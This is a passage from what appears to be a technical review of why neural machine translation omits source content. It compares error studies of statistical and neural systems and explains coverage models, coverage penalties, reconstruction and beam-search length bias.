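| Duplicated words | 1 | 2 |
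| Word order and fluency | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong meaning in context | 14 | 14 |
| All errors | 89 | 83 |

The neural system made three times as many missing-word errors as the statistical one, and they accounted for 16% of all its errors, compared with 4% for the statistical system. Crego and colleagues call missing words the "most salient" neural error, but they add that the reviewers found about half of these omissions acceptable, and even take them as evidence that the system can summarise. In one minor case, the French translation shortened "a week after the hurricane struck" to "a week after the hurricane", which loses nothing. In a major one, "As a working oncologist, Giordano knew" became "Giordano knew".

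Among major errors alone, the difference shrinks to 6 against 3. If each error were equally likely to come from either system, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about half the time. The sample is too small to establish an increase in serious omissions. But the overall finding is more believable because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own new product.

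*A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017), part of a project on translating online courses, compared phrase-based and neural translations from English into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. The 1,000 English segments were mostly subtitles from lectures on medicine, physics and social science, plus posts from a business course. Professional translators, two for German and three for each of the other languages, corrected the outputs and marked errors of inflection, word order, omission, addition and mistranslation.

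*Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017) reports that the neural systems made fewer errors in total than the phrase-based systems for all four languages, and fewer errors of inflection and word order. However, they made more omissions in Greek and Portuguese. They also made more additions in Greek, and more mistranslations in Greek and Russian. The paper mentions no increase in omissions for German or Russian.

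The paper's conclusion is broader than these results support. It attributes more omissions, additions and mistranslations to the neural model without limiting the claim to any language, but Greek was the only language in which all three increased. The other paper by Castilho and colleagues more accurately describes the results for these errors as mixed. The translators also rated adequacy on a scale from 1 to 4. The neural system's average rating was 0.06 points lower in German and 0.02 to 0.14 points higher in the other languages. None of these differences was statistically significant, so any additional omissions did not cause a large overall loss of meaning.

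Omission increased most in chemical patents, which Castilho and colleagues also describe in *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?* The statistical system was a commercial Chinese-to-English engine from Iconic Translation Machines, which had tuned it for patents over several years. It combined phrase-based, syntactic and rule-driven components. The neural systems were new recurrent networks with attention, trained on the same 13 million sentence pairs. Two reviewers examined 100 segments and named the main error in each. Omission made up 37% of the errors in the neural output and 8% of those in the statistical output. Sentence structure accounted for 10% of the neural errors and 35% of the statistical ones.

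This is probably the only comparison in which omission was the most frequent neural error, but the choice of labels contributed to this result. The reviewers had one label for omission but had to divide mistranslations among several, including wrong terminology and literal translation. Castilho and colleagues do not give the figures for those labels, so one of them could have been higher than 37%.

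The neural system was also poor, with only 2% of its segments free of errors, compared with 25% for the statistical system. It scored higher than the statistical system on patent titles, which averaged about 8 tokens (BLEU 37.5 against 32.0), but much lower on abstracts, whose sentences averaged about 42 tokens (13.4 against 28.3). The study is good evidence that an immature neural system could leave out a great deal from long technical sentences, but it provides little evidence of how a mature one would have compared.

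### Where omissions decreased

A second patent study found opposite results for two source languages. The Japan Patent Information Organization (Japio) translates foreign patents into Japanese for a search service. *Comparison of SMT and NMT trained with large Patent Corpora* (Kinoshita, Oshio and Mitsuhashi, 2017) compared Japio's phrase-based and neural systems in the 2017 Workshop on Asian Translation. The phrase-based systems rearranged each source sentence into Japanese order before translating it. They were trained on about 50 million sentence pairs, four to five times as many as the neural systems. One evaluator labelled the errors in 200 sentences for each language pair.

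| Errors in 200 sentences | English–Japanese, statistical | English–Japanese, neural | Chinese–Japanese, statistical | Chinese–Japanese, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission ("deletion") | 21 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Addition ("insertion") | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistranslation | 26 | 31 | 29 | 54 |
| Other, including grammar | 19 | 6 | 75 | 13 |
| Total | 76 | 45 | 126 | 92 |

When translating from English, the neural system left out far less than the statistical one (6 against 21). A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. When translating from Chinese, the neural system left out more (21 against 14), but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence for the decrease is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the increase, although both depend on one person's judgement.

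Mistranslation was the most frequent neural error in both language pairs, and it was more frequent in the neural output than in the statistical output. Kinoshita and colleagues blame rare technical terms. The neural systems had a limited vocabulary and fewer sentences to learn such terms from, and the separate model for translating unknown words did not work as well as the researchers had hoped.

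A larger study of English-to-Dutch translation also found a decrease. *A Fine-grained Error Analysis of NMT, PBMT and RBMT Output* (Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken, 2018) used 665 sentences from non-fiction, journalism and companies' external communications. It compared Google's phrase-based output from 2014 with its neural output from June 2017, and included a commercial rule-based system. For each omission, the annotators recorded how many words were missing and whether they were content words, which carry most of the meaning, or function words such as articles. An annotator also judged whether a reader who saw only the Dutch could tell that something was missing.

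| | Google, phrase-based | Google, neural |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2,272 | 1,191 |
| Omissions | 115 | 62 |
| Words left out | 125 | 93 |
| Words per omission | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Omissions of content words | 80 (70%) | 53 (85%) |
| Omissions invisible in the Dutch | 26 (23%) | 43 (69%) |

In this study, the neural system made 46% fewer omissions than the statistical one. Because its omissions tended to be longer, the number of missing words fell by only 26%. Omissions made up about 5% of all errors in both systems.

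Invisible omissions, which can't be detected from the Dutch alone, rose from 26 in the phrase-based version to 43 in the neural one, even though omissions as a whole nearly halved. In one example, the English describes a project "with which we would like to collaborate more effectively". The neural translation is good Dutch but means "with which we collaborate more effectively", so someone reading only the Dutch wouldn't know that the original expressed a wish.

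Van Brussel and colleagues did not have the same people annotate both systems. Two pairs of annotators had marked the phrase-based output for an earlier project, and one pair later marked the neural output. A more lenient pair would have found fewer errors of every kind, and the fall in omissions is close to the fall in all errors (48%). The annotators received written guidelines and reference translations, which should have limited this problem, but the exact size of the decrease is uncertain. The changes in length and visibility are probably more reliable, since they do not depend directly on how many omissions each pair found.

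The rule-based system left out less than the other two. It had 43 omissions, only 6 of which involved content words. Its translations were otherwise the worst of the three, with 3,140 errors.

The comparison with the most modern neural system also found fewer missing words. Mutal, Volkart and colleagues (2019), in *Differences between SMT and NMT Output*, trained a phrase-based system and a Transformer on the same 2.6 million segments of German and French text from the Swiss postal service. They used TER to count the differences between each system's output and an existing human translation of 1,736 segments from process manuals. They call a word missing from the output a "deletion", whereas Snover and colleagues count it as an insertion, the edit needed to correct it.

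| Differences from the human translation | Phrase-based | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 3,754 | 1,995 |
| Extra words | 1,869 | 1,305 |
| Substituted words | 3,881 | 3,470 |
| Word order | 895 | 557 |
| Total | 10,399 | 7,327 |

The Transformer had 47% fewer missing words than the phrase-based system, the largest drop for any type of difference. Many missing words were not omissions, because a correct translation can use fewer words than the reference. Substitutions and changes of order leave the number of words unchanged, so the phrase-based output must have been 1,885 words shorter than the human translation (3,754 missing words minus 1,869 extra ones), or roughly 5% of the text. The Transformer's output was only 690 words shorter, or roughly 2%. The Transformer had more missing words only in the 396 sentences for which the phrase-based system had the higher BLEU score,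 and the difference there was small (820 against 758).

### Why the studies disagree

All three clear decreases are in language pairs where the verb often has to move a long way, which may explain part of the pattern. Japanese clauses end with the verb, Dutch subordinate clauses usually do too, and a system that translates from German into French has to bring verbs forward from the end of the clause. Phrase-based systems often left out verbs in such pairs, as Ramm found for German.

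Castilho and colleagues give an example from their online courses in which the phrase-based system translated "Would you send just 10 materials that are the most suitable" into German without any word for "send". The neural system's translation was complete. German was one of the two languages in that project for which they mention no increase in omissions.

Verbs in French, Greek, Portuguese and Croatian tend to stay closer to their English positions, so a statistical system would lose fewer of them, and extra omissions by the neural system would show up as an increase. None of the studies tests this explanation, and the Chinese–Japanese result does not fit it, although the increase there could easily be due to chance. The statistical systems in the Japio study also rearranged the source sentences, which should have helped with verbs in both language pairs.

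The quality of the neural systems may also matter. Google's 2017 system, a large commercial product, and the Transformer of Mutal and colleagues, which had the newest design, both left out less than the statistical systems they were compared with. The Chinese-to-English patent system, which had by far the highest share of omissions, was new and generally did badly on long sentences. But quality cannot be the whole explanation, because Japio's English-to-Japanese system used fairly simple recurrent networks and still had few omissions.

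The statistical baselines varied just as much. In the Croatian study, the plain phrase-based system had one and a half times as many omissions as the factored one, so the choice of baseline considerably changed the apparent effect of neural translation.

### Mistranslation usually came first

Omission was rarely the most frequent neural error, even in studies where it had increased. Mistranslation made up 42% of the erroneous tokens in the Croatian neural output, four times omission's share. The Dutch study found 330 mistranslations and 62 omissions. The gap is smaller in the French figures, with 14 cases of wrong meaning in context and 13 of missing words, because Crego and colleagues split wrong meaning across several labels. Including minor errors of word choice, wrong prepositions and wrong expressions raises the first figure to 30.

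In the German translations of online courses, inflection accounted for 49% of the neural system's errors, so it was very probably the most frequent type. In the Transformer output that Mutal and colleagues analysed, substitutions outnumbered missing words by 3,470 to 1,995, although many of the substitutions were probably harmless synonyms.

Studies of neural systems alone confirm this ranking, though they cannot show whether omissions had increased. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reports an error analysis of 500 sentences from a strong neural system. Missing words ranked third, occurring in 5.46% of the sentences, after incorrect words (7.64%) and ungrammatical wording (6.33%).

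Elbayad and colleagues had two professional translators mark errors in 200 translated TED talk segments for each direction between German and English. The figures below are for their ordinary Transformer, which read the whole source sentence before translating. Each figure is the total number of errors marked by the first translator plus those marked by the second.

| | German to English | English to German |
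|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 457 | 202 |
| Omission | 96 | 126 |
| Addition | 95 | 35 |
| Grammar | 36 | 142 |
| All errors | 889 | 791 |

Omission was the second most frequent error in translation into English (11%) and the third most frequent into German (16%). The systems had learned from only 160,000 sentence pairs, so these rates are probably higher than those of commercial systems at the time.

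Additions were usually much rarer than omissions, and repetition was rarer still. The Dutch study found only 2 additions in the neural output, although it also labelled 15 unnecessary repetitions as grammar errors, up from 6 in the phrase-based output. Tu and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in their Chinese-to-English neural system, which under-translated 25.0% of source words and over-translated 4.5%. That exceptionally high omission rate shows how badly an early neural system could do on Chinese, and it probably helped make missing content known as the main neural failure.

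### How serious the omissions were

Only two of the comparisons asked people directly how serious individual errors were. Mutal and colleagues showed three of the postal service's translators 143 differences from each system and asked whether they would change them. The differences came from sentences in which one system had nearly matched the human translation and the other had not. The translators did not see the human translation or know which system produced each output.

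At least two of the three translators would have changed 69% of the differences in the phrase-based output, but only 15% of those in the neural output. In both, they most often wanted to change missing words, in about 20 of 25 cases for the phrase-based system and 2 of 6 for the neural one. This supports the idea that omissions are more serious than other errors, but six neural cases are far too few to be sure. The translators also agreed only slightly about the neural output (kappa 0.17).

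The French study does not support the idea. Its reviewers rated 6 of the 13 neural errors with missing words as major (46%), compared with 47 of all 83 neural errors (57%). They rated all 14 cases of wrong contextual meaning as major. However, the scale may not have suited omissions. Its rule was that an error was minor if a reader could still understand the sentence without the source, and a fluent sentence with a missing clause is easy to understand. The reviewers evidently did not apply this rule strictly, since they rated the error in the sentence about Giordano as major.

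When reviewers in the patent study chose the main error in each segment, they were indirectly judging seriousness, and they chose omission more often for the neural system. The Dutch results are also indirect evidence of seriousness, because the neural omissions more often involved content words and less often left any trace. Both traits make an omission more dangerous to someone who relies on the translation.

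The following table applies the four meanings to each comparison. "No ratings" means that nobody judged how serious the errors were.

| Comparison | Was omission the most frequent neural error? | Omission's share of all errors, statistical → neural | Did omissions increase? | Was omission the most harmful error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klubička and colleagues, English–Croatian | No, mistranslation was | 3.5% → 10.4% of erroneous tokens | Yes against the factored system, uncertain against the plain one | No ratings |
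| Crego and colleagues, English–French | No, wrong meaning was | 4% → 16% | Yes, 4 → 13, but about half were acceptable | Probably not |
| Castilho and colleagues, online courses | Very probably not in German, where inflection made up 49% of errors; no figures for the others | No figures | Yes in Greek and Portuguese; no increase mentioned in German or Russian | No ratings |
| Castilho and colleagues, Chinese–English patents | Probably | 8% → 37% of main errors | Yes, but the neural system was poor | Possibly |
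| Kinoshita and colleagues, Chinese–Japanese patents | No, mistranslation was | 11% → 23% | Uncertain, 14 → 21 | No ratings |
| Kinoshita and colleagues, English–Japanese patents | No, mistranslation was | 28% → 13% | No, 21 → 6 | No ratings |
| Van Brussel and colleagues, English–Dutch | No, mistranslation was | 5% → 5% | No, 115 → 62, but invisible ones rose from 26 to 43 | No ratings |
| Mutal and colleagues, German–French | No, substitution was | 36% → 27% of differences | No, 3,754 → 1,995 missing words | Possibly, based on six neural cases |

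## What stops a statistical decoder from skipping source words, and what does a neural decoder lack?

A phrase-based decoder has to account for every source word before it can finish, whereas a neural decoder can produce the end-of-sentence token at any point, even with source words left untranslated. This difference, which researchers often cite, can only partly explain missing content in neural translation, because phrase-based systems also omitted words, and in several of the comparisons they omitted more.

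### The coverage set

Tu and colleagues illustrate the coverage set with a source sentence of four words. The set starts at {0, 0, 0, 0}, meaning no word has a translation yet. If the decoder then uses a phrase pair that translates the second and third words together, the set becomes {0, 1, 1, 0}. The decoder cannot use those two words again, and a candidate is finished only when its set is {1, 1, 1, 1}, so every source word goes into exactly one phrase.

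Postponing source words also gives a partial translation no advantage. Koehn and colleagues group partial translations by the number of source words they cover, and compare them only within each group. In the running example, "The doctor did not stop the treatment" has the coverage set {1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1}, with a zero for *gestern*, so it is compared only with other candidates that cover seven of the eight words. Before comparing candidates, the decoder adds to each one's score an estimate for translating the remaining words, so a candidate does not score well merely because it has left the difficult words for later.

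Neural beam search compares partial translations with the same number of target tokens. One may already convey the whole source sentence and another only half of it, but the score has no term for this difference.

### How phrase-based systems omit words anyway

The coverage set records which source words were in the phrases the decoder has used, but not whether the translations of those phrases contain anything for each word. *An Empirical Study in Source Word Deletion for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) describes a phrase pair with three source words and two target words, in which the middle source word has no counterpart. The phrase pair "tacitly deletes" that word, but all three source words count as covered when the decoder uses the pair.

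Such phrase pairs come from the way developers extract phrases from word alignments. The words in a phrase pair may link only to each other, and a word with no links at all can't break this rule. Suppose the training data contains *Der Arzt hat die Behandlung gestern begonnen* with the translation "The doctor started the treatment yesterday", and the alignment program has failed to link *gestern* to "yesterday". The extraction rule then allows four phrase pairs:

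| Source phrase | Target phrase | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *die Behandlung* | the treatment | Correct |
| *die Behandlung gestern* | the treatment yesterday | Correct |
| *die Behandlung gestern* | the treatment | Omission |
| *die Behandlung* | the treatment yesterday | Addition |

All four go into the phrase table. If the decoder later picks the third one for a new sentence, "yesterday" is missing from the translation even though the coverage set is complete.

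Automatic word alignment often leaves words without a link. In *Are Unaligned Words Important for Machine Translation?*, Zhang, Matusov and Ney (2009) examined 10,565 Chinese–English sentence pairs that people had also aligned by hand. The usual automatic method left 23% of the words in each language unlinked, while the human annotators left 14% of the Chinese words and 11% of the English ones. Many of the words that the automatic method left unlinked therefore did have a translation. According to Zhang and colleagues, these wrongly unlinked words are usually content words.

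They illustrate the damage with a five-token Chinese question meaning "So why is that?", in which the English "is" had no link to a Chinese word. When phrases were limited to one word, their system produced "why is that is ?" A limit of two or three words produced "why that ?", and a limit of four produced the correct translation. Longer phrases help because a word without a link causes this ambiguity only at the edge of a phrase.

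A good translation sometimes has to drop source words. Chinese can express "according to the minister" with words that literally mean "according to the minister expresses", and good English leaves out the verb. Menezes and Quirk (2008), in *Syntactic Models for Structural Word Insertion and Deletion*, note that few systems allowed a single word to translate to nothing, so most phrase-based systems could drop a word only as part of a longer phrase. If a system did allow it, the decoder could delete the word at any point in the search with the same result, and it is hard to estimate when the deletion is right.

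Li and colleagues tried this on Chinese–English translation. They let any single source word translate to an empty symbol. In their most elaborate version, the probability of this depended on the surrounding words and the grammar of the sentence. They did not let longer phrases be deleted, because alignments that left two or more neighbouring words unlinked were much less reliable. BLEU rose from 29.8 to 31.7, but METEOR, which gives more weight to how much of the reference an output contains, fell from 52.1 to 51.6.

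A further test suggests that the deletions themselves were often harmful. Li and colleagues allowed word deletion while they tuned the weights of the component models, but switched it off for the test sentences. Both scores then rose further, to 32.1 BLEU and 54.0 METEOR. Deleting words helped on newswire, which made up most of the training data, but hurt on newsgroup posts and broadcast news. A system that may drop words needs good evidence about which ones are superfluous, and this evidence did not carry over well to other kinds of text.

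Huck and Ney (2012), in *Insertion and Deletion Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, tried to make harmful deletions less likely by adding scores that count the words in each phrase pair without a plausible counterpart on the other side. A word has a plausible counterpart if its probability of translating to some word in the other phrase exceeds a threshold. The best version raised BLEU from 25.2 to 26.2 on Chinese–English. But adding a different set of word-translation probabilities to the system raised it to 26.9, and the counts then brought no further gain. Huck and Ney did not count omissions, so the effect on missing content is unknown.

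*Error Analysis of Statistical Machine Translation Output* (Vilar, Xu and colleagues, 2006) gives an early count of how much these systems could leave out. It classifies the errors of a phrase-based system on news broadcasts and speeches from the European Parliament, and separates missing words that carry essential meaning from missing "filler" words, such as the "to" of an English infinitive. The figures below are percentages of all errors in the translation of written text.

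| | Chinese–English | English–Spanish | Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 27.5 | 19.9 | 26.0 |
| Missing content words only | 22.1 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Incorrect words | 27.9 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| Word order | 17.8 | 15.4 | 20.4 |

Missing content words are a better guide to omission than missing filler words, which may have had no counterpart in the source. They made up less than 8% of the errors in the Spanish pairs but 22% in Chinese–English, which is more than omission's share of the neural errors in the Croatian, French and Dutch comparisons. Even a small share can mean many omissions if a system makes many errors. The Chinese–English share was large and the system was very poor (16.5 BLEU), so the number of missing words must have been high.

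Missing content was therefore a serious problem in Chinese–English translation ten years before neural systems arrived, despite the coverage set. The coverage set does limit the size of each loss, because a phrase-based system can only lose words inside a phrase pair, and phrases are short. Nothing in a neural decoder prevents it from dropping a whole clause. This difference fits the Dutch comparison, in which the phrase-based system's omissions were shorter than the neural system's.

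### Giving a neural decoder a record

The attention mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues designed keeps no direct record of which source words it has already attended to. Whether the decoder has already translated a word affects that word's attention score only as far as the decoder's running state carries that information.

Tu and colleagues added an explicit record. Their model keeps a number $C_{ij}$ for each source word $j$, which starts at zero and grows with every target word $i$:

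$$C_{ij} = C_{i-1,j} + \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\Phi_j} = \frac{1}{\Phi_j}\sum_{k=1}^{i} \alpha_{kj}$$

The sum is all the attention that the word has received so far. $\Phi_j$ is the word's fertility, the number of target words that the model expects it to produce. In the sentence about airports that "were forced to close", one Chinese word produces the three English words "were forced to". Without the division, this word would look fully translated as soon as the decoder had written "were". The network predicts the fertility from the encoder's vector for the word:

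$$\Phi_j = N \cdot \sigma(U_f h_j)$$

Here $U_f$ is a set of learned weights, the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the largest fertility allowed. Tu and colleagues set $N$ to 2, so the model could not fully represent their own example.

The record then goes back into the attention score for the next target word:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh\left(W s_{i-1} + U h_j + V C_{i-1,j}\right)$$

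In this formula, $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state, and $v$, $W$, $U$ and $V$ are learned weights. Only the last term is new. If training makes a high $C$ lower the score, source words that have already received a lot of attention get less from then on. The other source words get more, since the attention weights for each target word sum to one.

Unlike a coverage set, this record can show a word as partly covered, say 40%, and it does not restrict the decoder. The decoder may return to a fully covered word, or write the end-of-sentence token while some source words have almost no coverage.

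Tu and colleagues also built a more flexible version, in which the record for each word is a vector of ten numbers. A small recurrent network updates this vector from its previous value, the new attention weight, the encoder's vector for the word and the decoder's state. This version has no explicit fertility, and training determines what the numbers represent.

They trained all the systems on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs and tested them on three sets of news and other text. The neural baseline averaged 28.32 BLEU, about the same as a phrase-based system (28.41). Summing the attention, with every fertility fixed at 1, raised the average to 29.42. Predicted fertilities raised it to 29.86, and the ten-number version reached 30.14. These changes added at most 0.1 million parameters to a network of 84.3 million, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the gain.

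Two evaluators then judged the translations of 200 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They found that the ten-number version under-translated 16.7% of source words, compared with 25.0% for the baseline. The share of over-translated words fell from 4.5% to 2.7%.

Much of the baseline's missing content came from long sentences in which it had skipped entire clauses. One source sentence covers Michael Jordan's scoring average, an operation three weeks earlier, and the team's record in the meantime, which was four wins and eight losses. The baseline left out the record, and the coverage version translated it as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8". Tu and colleagues count this as a repaired omission, but a reader still would not learn how the team had done, so the change partly replaced an omission with a mistranslation.

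### How much of the problem was the missing record?

The experiment is good evidence that the lack of a record was one cause of omission, since Tu and colleagues changed little else and under-translation fell by a third. The remaining omissions may have other causes, or the new record may have been too inaccurate to prevent them.

Tu and colleagues found that attention weights agreed poorly with alignments people had made by hand. The alignment error rate, where 0 is perfect agreement, was 54.7 for the baseline and still 50.5 for the best coverage version. A record that adds up these weights will therefore often count the wrong source word as translated.

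There is also evidence that omissions have other causes. In *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) started from a better baseline, trained on the same amount of data from the same sources. It had no coverage record, but it used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training to help it generalise), and its attention took the last word written into account. Evaluators found that it under-translated 18.2% of source words, compared with 16.7% for the earlier coverage model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used separate samples of 200 sentences, but it suggests that general improvements to the network could remove almost as many omissions as a coverage record did.

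Coverage also improved translation less when the baseline was stronger. Meng, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, added the ten-number version to a stronger network and raised BLEU by 1.0 (from 34.4 to 35.4), compared with 1.8 in the original experiment, though the test sets were partly different. Their own method reached 36.4. After each target word, it erases part of the encoder's vectors and writes new content into them, so the representation of the source sentence changes as the translation proceeds.

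Even that did not guarantee a complete translation. One of their source sentences was about the Philippine government's plan to hold preliminary discussions with the Philippine communists later that month on resuming formal peace talks. The baseline left out the resumption of peace talks. The coverage model included it but left out the preliminary discussions, and the new method included both but left out the communists.

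### Emptying the record instead of filling it

Mi, Sankaran and colleagues (2016), in *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation*, reversed the bookkeeping. Every word in the source vocabulary has its own learned vector of 100 numbers, which represents how much there is to translate. The vector starts out full, and the decoder removes part of it with each target word. In the simpler of two versions, the update is a subtraction:

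$$c_{t,j} = c_{t-1,j} - \alpha_{tj}\, W y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the vector for the target word just written, and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights that converts it to the right size. A source word that is usually translated as three target words can start with more to subtract, so the model doesn't need a separate fertility term. A second version uses a small recurrent network for the update, and Mi and colleagues also combined the two.

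They also tried adding a training term that penalises whatever is left in the vectors at the end of the sentence. This resembles the rule that a phrase-based decoder must reach {1, 1, 1, 1}, but the penalty applies only during training, so the system can still stop with some vectors nearly full when it translates a new sentence.

The combined version clearly improved Chinese-to-English translation, lowering half the difference between TER and BLEU from 15.7 to 13.1 (lower is better). The penalty on leftovers did not help, as the average with it was 13.2. Repetition fell sharply, with the number of repeated phrases of four or more words dropping from 209 to 50 on one test set.

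Mi and colleagues also presented the method as a remedy for dropped words, but they did not count omissions. The only indirect evidence is BLEU's brevity penalty, a factor that is below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. In the combined version it fell on all three test sets, for example from 0.96 to 0.92, so the output had become shorter. Removing repetitions also shortens a translation, so omissions may not have increased, but the better scores are no evidence that they decreased.

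### Penalising neglected words

A simpler method leaves the network alone and changes how beam search ranks candidates. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), on the system that replaced Google's statistical one, adds a coverage penalty to each candidate's score. In the notation used above, with $i$ for target words and $j$ for source words, it is

$$cp(x, y) = \beta \sum_{j} \log\left(\min\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_{ij},\ 1\right)\right)$$

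The inner sum is the total attention that source word $j$ received during the whole translation. If it is 1 or more, the logarithm is zero and the candidate receives no penalty for that word. Below 1, the penalty grows as the total falls, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength.

Suppose two candidates are identical except that one omits "yesterday", and that *gestern* received a total attention of 0.01 in that candidate. The logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so with $\beta$ = 0.2 the candidate loses 0.92, which is equivalent to multiplying its probability by 0.4. The penalty would therefore rank the complete translation first if the network had made the incomplete one twice as probable, but not if it had made it five times as probable. The penalty also cannot help when the beam contains no complete translation.

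Google combined the coverage penalty with length normalisation, which adjusts each candidate's score for its length. Together they raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, though the effect was smaller in models further trained with reinforcement learning. These figures do not separate the two adjustments, but *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that adding a coverage penalty to a sufficiently strong length penalty brought no further gain. Much of the benefit in Google's system may therefore have come from choosing longer translations, whichever source words they covered. Both results are in BLEU, so they do not show whether the coverage penalty prevented omissions that length normalisation did not.

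### Reconstructing the source

Tu, Liu and colleagues took a different approach, which does not depend on adding up attention weights. If a translation is complete, it should be possible to recover the source sentence from it. They added a second network, the reconstructor, which reads the decoder's states $s$ and tries to write the source sentence again, word by word:

$$R(x \mid s) = \prod_{j} R(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, s)$$

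Training then maximises the sum of two terms, the usual one for the probability of the translation and a new one for the reconstruction:

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log R(x \mid s)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1, so both terms count equally. When the system translates a new sentence, it ranks the finished candidates by the same sum. If the decoder's states contain no trace of *gestern*, the reconstructor has little information to reproduce it from, and the candidate gets a low score.

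The reconstruction score measured adequacy to some extent. For 200 sentences, it correlated at about 0.5 with two evaluators' ratings of adequacy and about 0.3 with their ratings of fluency. BLEU rose from 30.7 to 31.7 with a beam of 10 and to 32.9 with a beam of 100. Without reconstruction or any correction for length, a beam of 100 had made translations of the tuning data far too short, averaging 17.9 words when the references averaged 27.0. With reconstruction, the average was 27.1.

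The blind evaluations in the two experiments by Tu and different colleagues gave these percentages of source words:

| System | Under-translated | Over-translated |
|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| First baseline with coverage record | 16.7 | 2.7 |
| Stronger baseline | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| Stronger baseline with reconstruction | 16.2 | 2.4 |

Reconstruction removed only about a ninth of the under-translation, although the BLEU gain was larger than in the coverage experiment. In both experiments, over-translation fell by close to 40%, a larger proportion than under-translation. Mi and colleagues also found a large drop in repeated phrases, which fits this pattern.

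A likely reason is that repetition and omission need different remedies. The decoder only has to move on from a word it has already translated to avoid repeating it, but to avoid an omission it has to return to the skipped word and output something for it before ending the sentence. None of these methods gives the decoder a rule against ending early.

Reconstruction was also difficult to train. Tu, Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary translation model and then added the reconstructor. *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017) shows how much this order can matter. On one English-to-Japanese test, a system trained jointly with its reconstructor scored 26.0, while the version without joint training scored 30.8.

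### Attention does not measure translation

The coverage record and the coverage penalty both assume that a source word has been translated once it has received total attention of about 1, or as much as its fertility requires. Tu and colleagues themselves point out that this is wrong, because the encoder's vector for a source word also contains information about the words around it. The decoder can use the vector for the neighbouring word *nicht* to translate *gestern* correctly while giving *gestern* little weight. It can also give *gestern* a high weight while writing "treatment", and never write "yesterday".

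They had a practical reason to doubt that total attention measures how much of a word the decoder has translated. If it did, training the model to bring each source word's total attention closer to its predicted fertility should have helped. When they added a training term to do this, the alignments got slightly better but the translations got consistently worse, so they left it out.

The objection is more damaging to Google's penalty than to the coverage record. A network can learn during training how much weight to give an unreliable record, and the ten-number version does not have to represent a percentage. Google's penalty treats the sum as an accurate measure of how much has been translated. It can therefore lower the score of a complete translation whose attention was concentrated on neighbouring words, and it can miss an omission if the decoder attended to the word without translating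 it.

### After the Transformer

The standard Transformer has no coverage record, and coverage models did not become a regular part of Transformer systems. One obstacle is that the Transformer no longer has a single set of attention weights to add up. The base version of the 2017 model has six decoder layers with eight sets each, or 48 sets for every target token, and it isn't obvious which of them should count as coverage.

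Developers may also have seen less need for a separate record because a Transformer's decoder can attend directly to every token it has written, rather than depending on a running state. In principle, it can therefore work out which parts of the source it has already translated. Coverage models also brought smaller gains on better baselines, which gave developers another reason to do without them. It is unclear how much each of these reasons mattered. Even with direct access to earlier output, omission was still among the three most frequent errors of the Transformers that Elbayad and colleagues examined.

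Reconstruction was easier to carry over because it does not rely on a sum of attention weights. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes its use with Transformers and a weakness of the original version. Recovering the source from the decoder's states was too easy, so the reconstruction error soon became insignificant. A network can reserve part of its states for a copy of the source sentence, which would make *gestern* recoverable even if "yesterday" never appeared in the output. The remedy was to reconstruct the source from the system's own translations, so that the network could not copy back a source word whose translation was missing.

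## Why do neural models give high probability to translations that are too short?

Each additional token lowers the probability of a neural translation, so a complete translation can be less probable than an empty one, even if the network predicts each word well. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, counting the end-of-sentence token, and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.7. The translation's probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation consists of the end-of-sentence token alone. If the network gives that token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable.

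The network gave the correct first word 700 times the probability of stopping, so it made no obvious mistake at that step. The complete translation is still less probable than the empty one because its probability is a product of 19 more factors, each below 1. The problem is much worse with 40 tokens, where the complete translation would be more probable only if the probability of stopping at once were below about one in 1.6 million.

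### How a narrow beam hides the problem

Most systems never output the empty translation because beam search discards it at the first step, before the probability of the complete translation has fallen below that of the empty one. With a beam of 4, the decoder keeps only the four most probable first tokens, and an end-of-sentence token with a probability of 0.001 is very unlikely to be one of them.

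*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) gives an example from a real system translating a sentence about British women winning a rowing medal. By the third step, the correct translation was already less probable than the empty one. A beam of 10 discards the empty translation at the first step, where the end-of-sentence token ranked 622nd, but a beam of 1,000 keeps it, so the two can be compared.

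This explains an otherwise puzzling result, which Koehn and Knowles had reported in 2017, that wider beams can make neural translations worse. Murray and Chiang measured the effect on a Russian-to-English system:

| | Beam 10 | Beam 100 | Beam 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no length correction | 24.9 | 23.3 | 3.7 |
| Output length relative to reference | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| BLEU with length normalisation | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
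| BLEU with word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

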